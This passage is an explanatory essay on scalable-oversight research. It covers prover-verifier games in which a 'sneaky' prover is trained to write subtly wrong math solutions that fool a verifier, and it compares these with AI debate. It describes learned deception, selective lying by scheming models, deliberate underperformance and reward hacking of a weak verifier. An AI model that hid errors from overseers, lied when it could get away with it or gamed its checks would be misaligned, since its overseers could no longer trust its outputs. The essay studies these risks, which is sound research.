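1. The researchers trained a verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They gave the prover a problem and a random role, "helpful" or "sneaky". The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.
3. The prover wrote a batch of solutions, and the verifier scored them.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the prover according to its reward. In the next round, a fresh verifier trained on a mixture that included the new prover's solutions.

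The reward depended on V′, a solution's score minus the average score of its batch.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with a score above average | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with a score above average | −V′ | V′ |
| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a sneaky prover is asked for the sum of the angles in a hexagon. If it argues convincingly for 540 degrees and scores 0.8 above average, its reward is 0.8. An equally convincing argument for the correct answer, 720, gets −0.8. If it admits its mistake, the verifier will presumably score the solution below average, and the reward is −1. The sneaky prover therefore can't gain by giving up the lie and solving the problem correctly, as the solver did in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. But it can choose the wrong answer that is easiest to hide, whereas a debater has to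 defend the one it is given.

### How well the sneaky prover lied

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and some of them were terrible. In one problem, John spends three hours on three exams. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, and the task is to find how long the third takes. The prover wrote that 45 + 90 = 110, that 3 × 60 = 150 and that 150 − 110 = 33, and the verifier still gave the solution a high score.

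The error in a solution from a later round is much harder to find. Two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost, and each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The prover set the problem up correctly but divided 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so in its solution the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 checked the sneaky solutions in small portions, it also rated the average portion as more valid in later rounds. But the improvement was uneven, and another solution from the same round as the paint problem contains the claim that November has 11 days.

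A model learned to lie about mathematics when its reward depended on it, even though mathematics is where dishonest debaters most often reveal their dishonesty. Khan and colleagues' debaters may therefore have conceded partly because they had not been trained to lie, and not only because wrong answers are hard to defend. But the verifier in the main experiment was trained with only about a thousandth of the prover's compute, so a solution that fools it may not fool a better judge.

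Verifiers also became harder to fool as they trained on more of the prover's lies. Kirchner and colleagues tested them against separate provers that played only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's training compute, after the initial round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until the fourth round. So a strong enough judge trained on earlier lies could resist a prover trained only to mislead, even without an honest opponent, at least on problems where it could check every step.

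The evidence on human judges is weaker. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as its training progressed. Only a pilot with ten people included the sneaky prover's solutions. The participants judged a comparatively high share of these correctly, but a smaller share in later rounds. Since they saw the rounds in order over a month, fatigue could explain the decline, while practice could have made it look smaller than it was. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

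### How this differs from debate

Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to consultancy because the verifier never sees both sides at once. In a debate, an honest opponent could have pointed out that 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875, so the sneaky prover would probably have won less often. But the prover had no training in answering an opponent, and a model trained to lie in debates might learn to hide its errors better or defend them when challenged.

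Unlike Khan and colleagues' main judge, the verifier also learned from an answer key. Its growing resistance to lies comes partly from that training and might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

The results of Michael and colleagues' experiment may reflect the baseline more than debate itself, because the GPT-4 consultants were clumsy at deception. A model trained in the sneaky role would make a more demanding consultant, and debate's lead might grow if honest opponents could expose the trained model's lies.

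### When style gives the liar away

Models trained for different roles may also start to write differently. If the sneaky role has a recognisable style, a judge can learn to spot it without finding any errors.

Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by training a very small classifier to guess which role had produced a solution. They measured how often the classifier ranked a random solution from one role above a random one from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This rate was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last.

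The choice of reward made a large difference. An alternative version gave the same penalty to every solution that didn't fit its role (such as a correct one from the sneaky prover), however convincing it was. The two roles then stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the verifier had learned to recognise the roles instead of the mistakes.

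In a debate, such a cue would inflate judge accuracy, as concessions do, but it would be harder to notice because the debater would seem to be arguing in earnest.

Judges need labelled examples or feedback to learn most cues of this type. Khan and colleagues gave their human judges no feedback after the initial training, so those judges had little opportunity to learn them. A model judge that trains on debates has much more opportunity.

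Cues can also appear when both debaters share a prompt and train together. In a comment on the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan reports that in early experiments, Claude 2 debaters arguing for a wrong answer learned to always begin by saying that the correct one might look right at first glance. This opening made the judge more likely to side with the dishonest debater, but it stopped being a problem once the judge trained alongside the debaters. The habit also suggests that the debaters could often tell when their assigned answer was wrong without being told.

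### Lying on instruction and lying for a purpose

A helpful-only debater lies because its prompt requires it to, and a sneaky prover lies because its training rewarded lying. Neither needs a goal beyond the task, whereas the model that researchers worry about most would have its own reason to mislead people.

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the debate research at New York University and Anthropic, explained why researchers assign sides despite this difference. An audience member had suggested a format closer to peer review, in which authors defend claims they believe. Bowman replied that researchers can't assume a language model believes the answer it chooses to defend. He said its motives may be "somewhat alien" and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. But assigning sides doesn't reproduce the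 motives of a model with its own aims.

An instructed liar has to defend whatever answer it is given, while a model with its own aims could choose when to lie. Suppose an instructed liar fools the judge on 24 questions out of 100. A model that could predict which 24 would lie only on those, and every lie would succeed. The judge's 76% accuracy in the experiment would be a poor measure of the risk from such a model, especially if those 24 questions were the ones that mattered most.

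A model with its own aims might also lose on purpose. When two copies with the same hidden aim debate, a win for one of the answers might serve that aim. The copy assigned the other answer would then argue weakly, even if that answer was correct. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to create debaters that persistently underperform on some topics but not on others. They were studying "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that the reward cannot reinforce it.

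Deception may not require a false argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and argue honestly while using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't. An experiment that measures only whether judges pick the correct answer would miss this.

Kirchner and colleagues did observe misleading behaviour they hadn't asked for. In one comparison, they gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier. The prover learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, which often drove its share of correct solutions below 20%. But this doesn't show that the prover had an aim of its own, or even that it knew its solutions were wrong.

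A model instructed to lie is still useful for finding weaknesses in debate. If it regularly beats an honest opponent of equal ability, debate would probably also fail against a model that lies for its own reasons and is at least as capable. If it regularly loses, a model with its own reasons to lie might still succeed by choosing when to lie or by cooperating with the copy of itself it is debating. In 2023, Radhakrishnan listed testing debate against scheming models as a possible next step, and in 2026 Kenton and colleagues still left the effect of debate training on scheming and deception to future work.
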